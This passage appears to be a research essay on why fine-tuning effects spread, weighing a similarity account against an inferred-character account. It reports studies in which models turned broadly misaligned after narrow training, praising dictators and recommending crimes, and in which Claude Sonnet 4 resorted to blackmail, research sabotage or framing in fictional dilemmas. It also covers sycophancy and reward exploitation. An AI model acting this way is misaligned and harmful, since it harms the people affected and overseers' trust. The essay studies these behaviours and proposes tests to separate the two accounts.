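If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, a least squares fit to these cases puts all its weight on whether a value is unknown, so it predicts an immediate answer. A Gaussian smoother with a bandwidth of 1 puts 53% of its weight on asking. Gopher's needless question therefore counts against the linear fit and is compatible with a smoother. But a rule such as "ask at least once, then answer when nothing is unknown" fits the examples just as well. Neither account explains why Gopher did not follow the prompt's instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher dates from 2021 and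 is weak by current standards.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow type of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, their models praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The models' answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

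According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

A smoother that compared cases by topic would predict little change, because the cases most similar to a question about dictators would come from the model's earlier training, not from the code. The learned-algorithm account makes no clear prediction, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user" are both rules that fit the examples. The educational version is more useful because it contains nearly the same code. If it has a different effect, the model must be responding to something like the apparent intention behind the code.

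That comparison has not always produced the same result. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two data sets, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the educational version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the training responses.

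Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in some models, misalignment spread to unrelated questions when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. A kernel smoother that weighted the examples only by their content would behave the same way under both framings. The result is easier to explain if the model uses the examples to infer who is speaking, although a learned measure of similarity could also take the framing into account.

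Harmless behaviour can also spread beyond the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century. Bird names have little in common with a question about the current year, except that 19th-century text would contain both the old names and a date from that period.

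Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for more data sets like this. They found 6,575 that produce one of eight target behaviours, including the 19th-century character. Most of these data sets contain about 150 examples. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the data sets also produced the same behaviour in all five other models tested, so the effects depend largely on the data rather than the particular network. However, some data sets did not reproduce their effect when the team trained the same model again.

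Machine-learning researchers were poor at predicting which behaviour the data would produce. Given eight possible behaviours, they named the target behaviour 21% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, while the language model GPT-5.6 Sol named it 57% of the time. If similarity explains these effects, people mostly cannot see that similarity by reading the data. The search selected for surprising data, so these figures do not show how common such effects are in ordinary training.

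### Similar features or an inferred character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the most direct case that trained behaviour carries over according to similarity to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal vectors for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, then measured the distance from each test prompt to the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. In all 12 combinations of model and data set, answers to prompts farther from the training data tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

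This is good evidence that similarity matters, but the correlation overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation at the best layer for each model. For three of the four data sets, prompts that allowed more freedom in answering also tended to be closer to the training data. This may explain part of the trend, though it does not seem to do so for insecure code.

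Changing the format of training examples without changing their content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. For instance, a piece of bad medical advice became a computer function that returns the same advice.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the more a test prompt's internal vectors in Qwen models overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the vectors changed during fine-tuning. In one middle layer, the overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in a fitted curve, against 3% for random directions, but in the last layer it accounted for only 26%. These figures describe changes in the vectors, not in how harmful the answers were.

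The rival explanation is that the model infers a character from the training data and acts as that character everywhere. To find a representation of character, Nadaf had a model read identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The differences between the model's internal vectors under the two descriptions fell into small subspaces that were similar across four unrelated topics. Removing this subspace from the vectors throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

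The second result shows that the subspace can cause misalignment. The first is less informative than it seems, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so there was no narrow behaviour to generalise.

Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered four topics instead of one. This fits the inferred-character account, since bad advice on several topics is better evidence of a bad adviser. But it also fits the similarity account, because data on four topics will be close to more of the test questions.

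The two explanations are compatible. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so that the neural tangent kernel describes its effects. Let each prompt's features consist of a list t that represents its topic and a number c that represents the speaker and is the same for every prompt. Training on a prompt with topic t₁ then changes the response to a prompt with topic t₂ in proportion to

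t₁·t₂ + c²

The first term falls to zero as the topics become unrelated, but the second does not. In this model, an inferred character is a feature that makes all prompts somewhat similar, so the effect of training should fall with distance, as Li and colleagues found, and then level off above zero. Whether it levels off is therefore more informative than whether it falls.

Nadaf measured something close to this kernel: how much the first step of training would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Across groups of questions, this measure had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change over the next 375 steps. But the first step on harmless chat data raised the relative probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. The measure therefore seems to identify which questions are easily affected by training, but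 not which training data are dangerous.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one area, such as medicine, using many training settings. They compared the rate of unsafe answers in that area with the rates in others, after applying a probit transformation, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. For each pair of areas, the points from all the models lay close to one straight line. One of the models, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer, so the spread of unsafe answers between areas does not seem to depend on attention.

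Training only the last three layers made the lines less steep, meaning that unsafe advice spread less for the same amount of learning. For spread from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 when the team trained the last three layers and 0.63 when it trained the first three. But sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) was about equally common in familiar and unfamiliar areas, whichever layers the team trained. Sycophancy therefore behaves much like a general character trait, while unsafe advice depends more on the topic.

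*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on one topic to be evil, be sycophantic or confidently make things up also showed the trait on other topics. Evil appeared more weakly on those topics than the other two traits did.

A single evil character cannot be the whole explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment after training on different datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

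Other evidence fits both explanations equally well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified features in models that could cause or remove misalignment, then traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. This may be because the questions and answers are more similar to the test, or because villainous answers, unlike stories about villains, are evidence of the assistant's character.

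### Training models to behave well

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the same problem from the other side, asking which training makes good behaviour spread. Their tests put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. The team then fine-tuned it on different data sets:

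| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the misaligned responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the model discusses a user's dilemma, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The advice data still worked as well as a set 28 times larger. If closeness to the test determined the result, the dilemmas more similar to the test should have worked better.

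The advice data also differed in its responses, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. The quality of the responses therefore mattered far more than whether the situations resembled the test.

The second and third rows are the most useful for comparing the two accounts, because the dilemmas were of the same kind and the model always avoided the misaligned action. A kernel smoother over actions would have learned the same thing from both. The difference came from the reasons in the responses, which could have taught the model either a general rule or a more principled character.

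A low rate of misaligned behaviour on these tests did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of a wide range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. They describe the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was also trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

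Two other results fit the idea of an inferred character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

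OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AI worsened behaviour in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to say which of these explains the difference in results.

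Kutasov and colleagues write that these methods are not enough on their own to align a model. For example, they do not believe the methods would make a model less likely to learn to exploit flaws in its rewards. They also cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover.

Bad behaviour seems to spread more easily than good behaviour, partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They call misalignment broad if 6% of answers to unrelated questions are bad, but they consider alignment training a failure if 15% of actions are still bad. Both results could come from training that carries over only partially. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text wherever its safety training has gaps.

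### Changed weights and changed prompts

Most of these results come from fine-tuning, which uses examples to change the model's weights. In the regression studies, the weights stay fixed while the model reads examples in a prompt, and the dispute is about how it combines them. When a fine-tuned model answers a question, its training examples are not in the prompt, so its attention heads cannot average over them.

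A transformer could therefore fit a line to the examples in its prompt by least squares and still extend fine-tuned behaviour to new situations according to their similarity to the fine-tuning data. It could also do the reverse. A kernel over the examples in a prompt also differs from a kernel over training data, such as the one in Domingos's theorem.

Of these cases, only Gopher's needless questions and the misalignment caused by examples in a prompt involve fixed weights. These two are the closest to the regression studies, but they have no numerical inputs and no agreed formula for the right answer. Researchers have also disputed the claim that learning from a prompt resembles fine-tuning, so results from one may not hold for the other.

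### A test that would separate the accounts

A better test would vary how similar new cases are to the training cases while keeping the rule the same. For example, researchers could use apartment leases, half of which contain a hidden fee, to train a model to warn the user only when there is one. They would then test it on car-hire contracts, hospital bills and software licences, which are increasingly unlike the leases.

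Each test document would come in three versions that are identical apart from one clause. One has a hidden fee, one has no problem, and one has a different problem, such as a missing safety warning. The accounts predict different responses to an unfamiliar document:

| What the model learned | Hidden fee | No problem | Different problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy its response to similar documents | Same response to all three | Same response to all three | Same response to all three |
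| A rule about hidden fees | Warns | Does not warn | Does not warn |
| The character of someone who protects the user | Warns | Does not warn | Warns |

The first row assumes that one clause hardly changes a document's overall similarity to the leases. A near-copy of a training lease with the fee removed would be a further check. A model that copies its response to the most similar lease would still warn the user, while the other two would not.

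The researchers would need to choose a measure of similarity before training, such as distance between the original model's internal vectors. Otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by choosing a measure that depends only on the fee, just as a kernel that ignores symbols' names can follow an abstract rule. They would also need to check that the model can find the fee when asked, because a model that can't find it could omit the warning even if the rule had carried over.

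Even then, the test could not distinguish a protective character from a broad rule such as "warn users about anything that could harm them", because both predict the same behaviour. Looking inside the model might help. If the behaviour depends on a character, removing a representation like the one Nadaf found should stop the warnings about both kinds of problem but leave the model able to identify the problems when asked.

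Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Li and colleagues kept the content fixed and changed the format, which reduced the effect by about half. The effect would not have shrunk if the model had learned a rule purely about content, and it would have shrunk more if the model were a smoother that relied heavily on format. Kutasov and colleagues kept the type of situation fixed and changed the reasons given. Varying both in one experiment would show whether giving reasons makes good behaviour fade more slowly as situations become less familiar. Researchers could also compare fine-tuning with in-context learning directly by running the experiment once with the leases as fine-tuning data and once with the same leases as examples in a prompt.
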